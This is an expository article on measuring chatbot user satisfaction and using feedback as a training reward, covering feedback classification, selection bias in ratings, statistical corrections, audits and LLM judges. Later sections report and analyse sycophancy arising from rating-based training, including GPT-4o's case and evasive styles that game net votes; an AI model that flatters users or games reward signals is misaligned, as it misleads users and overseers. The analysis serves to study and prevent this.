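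Even with the definitions, Mixtral's labels were rough. One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and marked 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them praise. Mixtral found 58 of the 101, named the right type for 38, and raised 76 false alarms. Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one case, a chatbot had explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, and the researcher labeled it a new question. Mixtral did not mistake praise for complaint or the reverse.

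The method produced about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the full collection, with roughly 15 negative for every positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this imbalance to complaints being more useful to the user than thanks, the same explanation given in the Google study of programmers.

They then fine-tuned a small model on about 8,400 answers that had drawn praise. GPT-4, as judge, preferred this model to the original 78% of the time. It also preferred a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers to the original 75% of the time. As at eBay, most of the benefit came from training on the right kind of text, and the feedback added only a little.

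### A stricter test of the labels

Liu and colleagues gave this method a harder test. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers labelled about half the conversations separately and agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70.

In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The LMSYS conversations overstate how common feedback is, because they include only those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found some. But the WildChat conversations were a random sample, and the second message counted as feedback in 30 of 34 cases.

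The team then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same labelling, using a new prompt with worked examples. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it recognised the feedback 81% of the time. On complete conversations, it labelled between 42% and 55% of messages correctly, depending on how many categories it had to choose from. It scored 42% when it only had to choose between feedback and no feedback, where random guessing would get half right. It missed nearly two thirds of the feedback that humans had marked, and the older prompt did even worse.

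Training on the feedback gave mixed results. The team used the labels to find conversations in which a user had complained. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the chatbots in the logs, wrote a new answer to the original request, with or without the complaint in its input. The team then trained smaller models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by annotators, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B trained on WildChat conversations.

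| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing the complaint to the stronger model helped most on the easy questions and hurt most on the hard ones, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Random requests were the best source of training data on WildBench, so knowing where users had complained gave no advantage there.

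### Why two classifiers disagree

Recent attempts to measure user satisfaction from messages appear to have produced incompatible results. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Chatterji and colleagues ran an OpenAI classifier on messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025.

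Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. In the WildChat sample, a message was positive only if the user openly approved of the answer. OpenAI's classifier looks for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and can also answer "unknown". The company hasn't published the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how strong a sign has to be to count. If someone reads a recipe and then asks which wine goes with it, a strict classifier would label that neutral, while a more generous one would label it good.

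In Peng and colleagues' data, the ratio of complaints to approval depends heavily on what counts as approval. They checked 200 of the labelled messages by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, while the rest were relevant follow-up questions. For their final dataset, they counted engaged follow-ups as approval, relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the user had responded positively on the same topic within two turns, and dropped the remaining neutral messages. By their figures, roughly 55,000 of the resulting 186,000 labels are positive. Complaints then outnumber approval by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 17 to 1, in conversations from the same source.

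The most generous rule would count every user who doesn't complain as satisfied. Applied to the original 10,000 messages, it gives 83% satisfied and 17% dissatisfied, a ratio of nearly five to one, which is slightly higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI can't have used exactly this rule, because it had an "unknown" category. But both findings could be right even if WildChat and ChatGPT users were equally satisfied.

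WildChat's users and the ChatGPT users in OpenAI's data probably weren't equally happy. WildChat's users had free access to older GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, whereas OpenAI sampled ordinary ChatGPT users up to mid-2025. The mix of topics matters too. In OpenAI's data, good interactions outnumbered bad by more than seven to one when people were chatting, role-playing or talking about their lives, by 2.7 to one for technical help, and by 1.7 to one for images and other media. Some of that difference may reflect manners, because people who chat with a bot for company are likely to be more effusive than people debugging with it.

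OpenAI's labels also rest on a judgement that people find very hard to make. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter post about the study, the human annotators who checked the classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations reached a kappa of only 0.13 on interaction quality, compared with 0.46 on topic. Kappa can be low when almost every item belongs in the same category, so 0.13 may understate their agreement. Still, it is far below the 0.70 that Liu and colleagues reached by asking what the user had written. Annotators can mostly tell from the text whether a message contains a complaint, but they have to guess whether the user was satisfied.

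Chatterji and colleagues report that messages asking for information or advice scored better than others on both the classifier and users' thumbs ratings. The two measures therefore rank broad kinds of use similarly, which is reassuring. But they could still disagree about many individual answers, and a company that wants to train on those answers needs them to be rated correctly.

The OpenAI result also complicates the previous section's idea that people type their complaints and reserve the thumbs buttons for praise. If that fully explained how people give feedback, ChatGPT users' messages should look mostly negative. They don't under OpenAI's definition of praise, though they might under a stricter one.

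### Praise for the wrong answer

Better labels would still record satisfaction instead of quality, and the two differ most clearly when users ask for something they shouldn't get. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 6,000 user messages. In both collections, messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the team read some of them, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised the chatbot to coax it into going further.

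Peng and colleagues found the reverse case, in which users complained after a chatbot rightly refused a request. They used a language model to look for these unjustified complaints and corrected about 572 labels, a tiny fraction of their dataset. With the corrections, the reward model scored a proper refusal higher than a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them.

The corrections made the reward model worse at recognising when a harmless request deserved a proper answer, and its score fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. But a few hundred angry users had been enough to teach it that refusing was nearly always wrong. Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic (under 3% of answers in Liu and colleagues' samples), so there may be few other examples to outweigh the complaints.

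### The users who never reply

Abandonment, session length and return visits are recorded for almost every user, but they are the hardest signals to interpret. A typed complaint is much clearer, but it exists only if the user stays to write it. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, only 334,319 went beyond the first exchange, so the other two thirds have no follow-up message to classify.

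This is the same selection bias that affects thumbs ratings, and it can make estimated satisfaction too low or too high. Suppose again that 80,000 of an assistant's 100,000 users are satisfied with the first answer. If 25% of the satisfied users and 65% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the company receives 33,000 follow-up messages. Even if a classifier labeled every message correctly, the company would estimate satisfaction at 61%. If 37% of the satisfied users and 17% of the dissatisfied ones reply instead, the company receives the same number of messages but would estimate satisfaction at 90%. The company can't tell from the number of replies which case it is in.

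Within a conversation, no user message follows the last answer. A programmer might complain about two failed scripts and leave happily with the third, so the log holds two complaints and no sign of success. In their phone study, Williams and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants how satisfied they were with each task. If someone was satisfied, only the last search counted as a success and the earlier ones counted as failures. A company that has only the log can apply the same rule, but it has to guess whether the last answer succeeded.

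Users also let many errors pass without comment. Annotators who analyzed 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of negative feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found negative feedback more than twice as often in the newer LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, and they suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. If so, a better model could receive more complaints per error than a worse one did, and a company that compared them by complaints would underestimate the improvement.

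Click data is also incomplete. At eBay, a translated title entered the log only when a shopper clicked on it, so the log omitted any title translated so badly that no shopper found the product. Kreutzer and colleagues then discarded 85% of the logged clicks to avoid errors from search and query translation. Chatbot users copy emails and code far more often than answers to quick questions, so copy counts overrepresent writing and programming.

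OpenAI's sample left out conversations that users had deleted and all conversations from people who had opted out of training or weren't logged in. If people are more likely to delete a conversation that went badly, the ratio of good to bad interactions will look higher than it was.

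## Estimating true quality from a few unrepresentative ratings

Some users are more likely than others to appear in a company's records, whether it collects ratings or data on behaviour. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this. The assistant with 100,000 conversations is a useful test of them because we know that 80% of its users are satisfied, although only 40% of its ratings (400 of 1,000) are thumbs-up.

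At best, correcting the ratings recovers satisfaction. To estimate quality, somebody has to check the answers.

### How much a thousand ratings are worth

The covariance formula given earlier follows from the definition of an average. Let R be 1 for a user who leaves a rating and 0 for everyone else, and let S be satisfaction, scored 1 or 0 as before. The share of thumbs-up is the average of R × S divided by the average of R. Subtracting true satisfaction, the average of S, gives

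error = (average of R × S − average of R × average of S) ÷ average of R.

The part in brackets is the covariance. With the example's participation rate of 0.01, the error was −0.4.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this formula to separate how much data there is from how biased it is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between rating and being satisfied, f is the participation rate, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction. In the example, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, the square-root term in the identity is 9.95, and ρ is about −0.10, so their product is again −0.4. The identity is exact whatever people's reasons for rating, as long as their ratings are honest.

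A correlation of only −0.10 makes the thousand ratings about as accurate as one rating from a randomly chosen user. An estimate based on that one rating would typically be off by σ, or 40 percentage points, and the estimate from the thousand ratings is also off by 40 points.

Meng applied the same reasoning to polls before the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, these polls had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster so had been only −0.005, their answers together would have been as informative as a random sample of about 400 people.

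More ratings of the same kind don't help. A hundred times the traffic would shrink the usual 95% margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate would still be the same wrong figure of 40%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A post on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), traces the paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error.

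Persuading more people to rate may not help either. If a more prominent button made everyone twenty times as likely to leave a rating, 10% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied users would do so. The participation rate would rise from 1% to 20%, but the thumbs-up share would still be 40%. Higher participation reduces the error only if it brings the ratio between the two groups' rates closer to 1.

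### Correcting with the response ratio

If the company knew the response ratio, it could correct the figure in one line, by rearranging the earlier formula for the odds of a thumbs-up:

odds of satisfaction among all users = odds of a thumbs-up × response ratio.

The observed odds are 400 to 600, or two thirds. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. But the answer depends heavily on the ratio the company assumes.

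| Assumed response ratio | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 3% | 80% |
| 12 | 0.45% | 5.4% | 89% |

Every row produces exactly 400 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, so the company can't use the counts to tell which row is true. Without any assumption about which users leave ratings, it can conclude only that at least 400 users were satisfied and at least 600 were not, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%.

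One more fact, such as how often satisfied users leave ratings, would be enough to answer the question. If the company knew that they rate 0.5% of the time, it could divide 400 by 0.005 and get 80,000 satisfied users. But that fact has to come from outside the ratings. As Meng points out, everyone in a sample has responded, so the sample can't show how the chance of responding depends on the answer.

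Signals that record only approval, such as copying or Meta's hearts, give the company even less information. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, and that standard debiasing methods need explicit labels.

### Weighting the ratings

The company can't see the response ratio, but it might reweight the ratings using something it can see about every conversation, such as the topic. Statisticians call this post-stratification. The company calculates the thumbs-up share within each topic, then averages those shares, weighting each by the topic's share of all traffic. This method assumes that within a topic, users who rate are as satisfied as users who don't.

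Suppose 20,000 of the conversations are about code, where 60% of users are satisfied, and 80,000 are about everything else, where 85% are. Overall satisfaction is again 80%. Users rate 3% of the code conversations and 0.5% of the others, regardless of whether they are satisfied, so the company gets 600 ratings of code and 400 of the rest. The raw thumbs-up share is 70%, because code makes up 60% of the ratings but only 20% of the conversations. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%.

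Under the original rating habits, satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, in both topics. Code gets 60 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down, and everything else gets 340 and 360. The thumbs-up shares are 20% and about 49%, and reweighting them gives 43%. That is barely better than the raw 40%, because nearly all the bias is within topics, where the method assumes there is none.

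Inverse-probability weighting is more flexible. It divides each rating by the chance that the user would leave one, so a rating from someone with a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200 users. In the example, if the chances are correct, each thumbs-up counts as 200 users and each thumbs-down as about 33, which recovers the true totals of 80,000 satisfied and 20,000 dissatisfied users.

Those chances are hard to find. A company can use topic, language or past activity to estimate how likely someone is to rate, because it has that information about everyone. But it has no record of whether users who didn't rate were satisfied, so its estimates can't account for satisfaction directly. If it uses topic alone, inverse-probability weighting is the same as reweighting by topic and gives the same 43%.

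Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, derived the error that results when the assumed chances of a rating are wrong. On average, the method weights each case by its true chance of a rating divided by its assumed chance. If the company in the example assumes 1% for everyone, it counts each satisfied user as half a user and each dissatisfied user as three. Small chances also make the estimate unstable, because one rating may stand for thousands of users.

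TikTok uses this kind of weighting for short surveys that it places between videos. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a user will submit an answer, mainly from features of the user and the video. One of the most important features is how many surveys the user has submitted before. TikTok then gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond, and uses the weighted answers to train a second model that predicts which videos users will dislike or find inappropriate.

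After the launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed. The weights correct for some people being more likely than others to answer surveys, but not for the same person being more likely to answer after a bad video, because the prediction leaves out what the person thought of the video.

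### Missing ratings in music

Selection models, the third approach, estimate what people think together with how their opinion affects whether they rate, rather than taking the chance of a rating as given. They can therefore account for people who rate because they are dissatisfied, but the analyst has to assume a particular form for the link between opinion and the chance of rating.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners influenced what they heard by rating songs from one to five stars. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked listeners how their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). Of the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, about 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and only 37%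 for songs they felt neutral about.

The researchers then asked each listener to rate ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for the songs the same people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, a listener rated the same song both times, and the two ratings agreed well, so people hadn't simply become stricter in the survey. Part of the difference arose because the service played songs that suited each listener's taste.

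The LaunchCast ratings are biased towards praise, the opposite of the running example. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, explain that listeners could control the music only by rating songs, so they had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated and no reason to rate the rest. Users gain no such control by giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, so the rates at which LaunchCast listeners rated songs can't be used to estimate the rates for a chatbot.

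Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested two selection models on these data. In one, a rating's chance of appearing in the data depended on its star value. The other also allowed for some songs getting more exposure than others. Both predicted ratings of randomly chosen songs significantly better than models that ignored selection. On songs that listeners had chosen to rate, the best model that ignored selection predicted better, so a company that tested only on those ratings would have picked a model that was worse on randomly chosen songs.

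Schnabel and colleagues greatly improved predictions on the same data with inverse-probability weighting. They set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the true frequency of each star value. By comparing those frequencies with the 300,000 or so voluntary ratings, they estimated how likely listeners were to rate a song at all, depending on how many stars they would give it. Weighting each voluntary rating by the inverse of that probability reduced the average squared error in predicting the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

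The researchers also tried the method without a random sample, on ratings of coats by 290 people in a simulated online shop. They estimated the chance that a shopper would rate a coat from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This assumes that, given those facts, the shopper's opinion of the coat doesn't affect whether they rate it. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The gain was larger on the dataset with a random sample, but the two datasets differ in many ways, so I wouldn't attribute the whole difference to that sample.

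Selection models probably have less data to learn from with chatbot answers than with songs. Thousands of people may rate the same song, and each of them rates many others, so a model can guess a missing rating from listeners with similar taste. Usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer, and most users leave no ratings that a model could use to learn their taste.

### A simulation with chatbot answers

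Morandi and Viswanathan tested several of these corrections on chatbot answers. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted the 62.5% that scored 7 or more as satisfactory. They grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 topics and then simulated users who rated some of the answers.

Depending on the topic, satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of leaving a rating, and dissatisfied users were one to ten times as likely to leave one. All ratings were honest. The researchers then hid the GPT-4 scores and tried to recover the 62.5% from the ratings.

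| Method | Assumption about who rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up | Raters are typical of all users | 26.2% | not given |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Raters are typical within each topic | 37.9% | not given |
| Basic topic model | Raters are typical within each topic | 36.4% | 33% to 40% |
| Shared rates | Satisfied and dissatisfied users differ, equally in all topics | 84.7% | 83% to 86% |
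| Separate rates, vague | The difference varies by topic, with little assumed about its size | 30.0% | 14% to 53% |
| Separate rates, informed | The difference varies by topic, around an assumed size | 54.8% | 38% to 72% |

The first three estimates fail because most of the bias is inside the topics, as it was in the worked example. The basic model, the core of the method in Gupta and Morandi's earlier disclosure, also understates the uncertainty. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new rating habits, the model's narrow interval never contained the true value.

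The shared-rates model overshoots because it assumes the same two rating rates for every topic, although the rates differ between topics. The vague model lets the rates vary by topic, but each topic then has three unknowns (satisfaction and the two groups' rating rates) and only two counts to estimate them from (total ratings and positive ratings). This is also why the rows of the response-ratio table fitted 400 and 600 equally well.

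The informed model did best because the researchers supplied the missing information. They assumed that satisfied users rate around 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to rate, and they allowed a fairly wide range for both figures. The model's interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it was typically about 40 points wide, and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50.

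The simulation also favoured this model, because satisfied users' rating rates averaged 7%, exactly where the researchers had centred their assumption, and the example above showed that this rate alone is enough to work out satisfaction. When the researchers made dissatisfied users no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there and was off by 12.5 points, while the plain share of thumbs-up was off by only 2.5.

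For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating the assumed rates from the counts on the company's dashboard, supposing that about half of users are satisfied. The satisfied users' rating rate is then twice the number of thumbs-up per conversation, and the response ratio is thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. In the running example, these are 0.8% and 1.5. Putting 1.5 into the odds formula returns the assumed satisfaction of 50%.

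The shortcut returns 50% whatever the counts are, because it started from 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the ranges around their assumptions are wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality, which they put between 30% and 70%. The assistant's 80% is outside that range. If rating habits stay the same, a company that set its assumptions this way could still track changes from one model to the next, but its starting level would be a guess.

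The study has other limits. The "true" value is GPT-4's opinion, and every simulated user agreed with it. About 17% of the retained answers got a rating, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the paper gives for real products. The researchers also dropped 49% of the answers because their software couldn't place them in any topic. A company that did the same would have no estimate for about half its traffic, including its most unusual requests.

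A company also can't pick the right correction by checking which one fits its ratings best. The basic and informed models predicted the simulated counts almost equally well, though one was off from the true value by 26 points and the other by 8. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have judged. But if those conversations are a random sample, they already provide their own estimate.

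### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the company draws 400 of its 100,000 conversations at random and has someone judge every one. If 80% of the answers are good, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. About 95% of such audits will land between 76% and 84%. The thousand volunteered ratings were off by 40 points.

The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 400 conversations would work equally well for a product that has a hundred million of them. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the soup is well stirred. Judging 400 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, which is little work for a large company.

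Audits are less practical for detecting small differences between models. Halving the standard error takes four times as many conversations, and comparing two models takes an audit of each. With 400 conversations per model, the difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the company could easily miss an improvement of 2 points. Audits also intrude on users' privacy, because staff have to read their conversations. If the company leaves out users who have refused such review, the sample is no longer quite random.

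### Who should judge

Who should judge an answer depends on what the company wants to estimate. The user knows whether the answer was satisfying, while an outsider reading the log often has to guess. But a programmer who runs the code, or a doctor who reads the medical advice, may find an error the user missed. Experts also disagree with each other, so the company needs written instructions for them and at least two opinions on some conversations.

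Language models can judge every conversation cheaply, but their reliability depends on the question. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks, compared an automated judge with one researcher's manual audit of 2,880 decisions. The two agreed on 94.0% of decisions overall, but agreement fell to 81.6% on the most subjective question, whether an assistant's unprompted initiative had been beneficial.

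Predicting what a particular user thinks seems to be even harder. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers asked users of a personalised research assistant which parts of its output they liked. Four language models, given the same context as the users and six worked examples, then tried to predict the answers. None did better than always guessing the most common answer.

A more specialised judge may do better. *BoRP* (2026) describes a tool that estimates user satisfaction from a language model's internal activity instead of prompting the model for a judgement. Its developers trained it on 700 expert annotations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.80 against human judgements, compared with 0.73 for a leading general-purpose model. It costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations, which is cheap enough to run on all traffic. But the experts were judging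 other people's satisfaction, and the tool will learn any mistakes the experts share.

A company can use a biased judge if it measures the bias. In prediction-powered inference, the model judges every conversation and people judge a random few. The company then adds the average difference between the people and the model to the model's overall score:

estimate = model's average on all conversations + average of (human verdict − model's verdict) on the random sample.

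For example, the judge model might approve 88% of all 100,000 answers. On the 400 that people also judged, it approves 87% and they approve 79%. The correction is −8 points, which brings the estimate to 80%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates the method with a judge that favours long answers. The method works even if the judge is biased, but the human labels have to be good and the labelled answers have to be chosen at random. Using conversations that users had chosen to rate would reintroduce the selection bias.

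Using the model can reduce the error only modestly. If it disagrees with people on 12% of the answers in this example, the standard error falls from 2 points to about 1.7. People still have to judge a few hundred conversations, and the company has to run the model on all the others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares this approach with plain human audits and finds that which is cheaper depends on how well the model separates good answers from bad and on what each kind of review costs. For human audits, it suggests grouping answers by how confident the chatbot was and sampling from each group. Confidence only guides the sampling, so it doesn't have to be a reliable measure of correctness.

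### Asking users at random

To measure satisfaction, the company can survey users, as long as it chooses whom to ask. Some won't answer, and those who do may again be unrepresentative. To correct for this, the company can follow up with a random sample of those who didn't answer.

Suppose the company asks 2,000 randomly chosen users whether the assistant's answer helped, and 20% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied users reply. It gets 480 replies, 67% of them positive. That is much closer to the true 80% than the thumbs ratings were, but still 13 points too low. The company then picks 200 of the 1,520 people who didn't reply and tries harder to reach them, with reminders, a shorter question or a small payment. If all 200 answer, about 84% will say they were satisfied.

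The people who replied at once represent 24% of users, and the rest represent 76%. Combining them gives 0.24 × 67% + 0.76 × 84%, or 80%, with a standard error of about 2 points. If only 150 of the 200 can be persuaded to answer, the other 50 represent 19% of all users. Without an assumption about those people, the estimate could be anywhere in a 19-point range, which is wide but far narrower than the range from 0.4% to 99.4% that the thumbs ratings allowed.

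As with ratings, a later reply is better evidence of quality than an immediate one. But the people who are hardest to reach may have forgotten the conversation, or may give a polite answer just to end the reminders.

A random survey of this kind can also make the thumbs ratings more useful. If the survey finds that 80% of users are satisfied, the company can estimate that its 400 thumbs-up came from among about 80,000 satisfied users and its 600 thumbs-down from among about 20,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives a response ratio of 6. Allowing for the survey's margin of error, the ratio is between about 5 and 8. The company can then apply this ratio to later ratings, and repeat the survey whenever it changes the buttons or the model.

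## Turning feedback into a training reward

When OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became sycophantic. If dissatisfied users are the most likely to rate, one might instead expect their ratings to make a model timid or apologetic. But a general tendency among raters to be harsh or lenient does little damage by itself, because training mostly compares answers with one another. The ratings distort training when some kinds of answer get fewer complaints, or more praise, than they deserve.

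### Why a constant error cancels

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting their average score from each answer's score. *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes this step.

Suppose that answer i has a true worth of qᵢ, and that its score also contains an error b, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. After the subtraction,

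(qᵢ + b) − average of (q + b) = qᵢ − average of q.

An error that adds the same amount to the rewards for both answers also cancels out when a company trains a reward model on choices between them. Liu and colleagues point out that the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

A response ratio that is the same for every answer acts like b, because dividing the odds by a fixed number subtracts a fixed amount from their logarithm. If the running example's ratio of 6 held for every answer the assistant might give, the ratings would understate satisfaction but still rank the answers correctly.

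When the errors differ, they no longer cancel. For two answers with errors b₁ and b₂, the difference in scores is

(q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

Training favours the worse answer whenever the gap in errors is larger than the gap in worth and points the other way.

### Three styles of answer

Suppose the company tries three styles, each in 100,000 conversations. Style A is the assistant from the running example. Style B is more agreeable and satisfies slightly fewer people, but its dissatisfied users complain half as often as Style A's, perhaps because complaining about a friendly assistant feels awkward. Style C is evasive and satisfies far fewer people, but its answers are so bland that hardly anyone gives feedback.

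| | A: direct | B: agreeable | C: evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Thumbs-up | 400 | 375 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down | 600 | 375 | 80 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Thumbs-up minus thumbs-down | −200 | 0 | −20 |

Both worse styles, B and C, beat A on the share of thumbs-up and on net votes. Every rater was honest, and for all three styles dissatisfied users were more likely to rate than satisfied ones. The order reversed because the response ratio fell from 6 for A to 3 for B and 2 for C.

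Counting thumbs-up alone would rank the styles correctly here, but only because satisfied users of A and B click equally often. If B's warmth raised the click rate among its satisfied users from 0.5% to 0.6%, B would collect 450 thumbs-up and rank first by this measure too.

The rates in the table are invented, but the mechanism has a more general form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on the covariance, across the answers it already gives, between endorsing the user's belief and earning reward. If the model endorses the user in a share p of its answers, that covariance is

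p(1 − p) × (average reward when it endorses − average reward when it doesn't).

The overall level of the rewards again cancels out, leaving only the gap between the two averages. Such gaps were common in the team's computational experiments, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people choosing between answers tend to prefer the one that matches their own views, which would produce such a gap.

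As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. A company using it would need to detect endorsement reliably and avoid discouraging the model from agreeing with users who are right.

### What to do with silence

The ways of scoring the three styles also differ in how they treat users who give no feedback. The share of thumbs-up excludes these users. Net votes count each of them as 0, halfway between a thumbs-up at +1 and a thumbs-down at −1. Meta's hearts also count them as 0, but on that scale 0 is the lowest label.

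If the company discards silent conversations, it doesn't have to guess what silent users thought. Peng and colleagues did this when they dropped the remaining neutral messages from their WildChat data. But the company then judges each style entirely by the people who reacted to it, and for style C, users reacted in only 140 of 100,000 conversations.

Scoring silence as zero uses every conversation, and it prevents a few enthusiasts from giving a high score to a style that most users ignored. But it also makes it matter whether raters lean positive or negative. When most reactions are negative, silence scores higher than the average reaction. A style so bland that nobody rated it would score 0, tying with B and beating A by 200 votes. When most ratings are positive, the model gains by provoking reactions of any kind.

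A reward model trained on heart reactions predicts the chance that a user both likes an answer and gives it a heart. It will therefore score a warm goodbye higher than an equally good paragraph about tax, because people are more likely to put hearts on goodbyes. Meta's decision to include hearts at a hundred times their natural rate does no comparable harm, because it multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by roughly the same factor for every answer and leaves the ranking unchanged.

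The third option is to estimate what silent users thought. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents a method for signals such as copying, where the log records only approval. It trains two predictors side by side. One estimates q, the chance that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that a user who likes such an answer will copy it. If the user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

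q(1 − t) ÷ (1 − qt).

When a user doesn't copy an answer with q = 0.8, the chance that they liked it depends on t. If the answer is code that nearly every satisfied user would copy (t = 0.9), the chance falls to 29%. If it is small talk that almost nobody copies (t = 0.01), the chance stays at about 80%. The method uses these probabilities as labels to train both predictors, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

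The log records only how often people copy, which is q × t. If users copy 24% of answers of some kind, perhaps 80% like them and 30% of those copy, or perhaps 30% like them and 80% of those copy. The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden groups are correct, but the company doesn't know whether they are. They tested the method on public datasets with known preferences, after simulating which users would act.

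A survey of random users could resolve this, as it did for overall satisfaction. But reliably distinguishing style A from style B would take around 1,600 replies per style, and a chatbot can vary its answers in far more than three ways.

### Cursor Tab puts a price on saying nothing

Cursor Tab is an autocomplete tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs on every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. The model can choose to show no suggestion, so the training reward must assign a value to the model's own silence. Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes a programmer's next edit is impossible to predict.

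Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple version. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one they reject, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is above zero exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The same method works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

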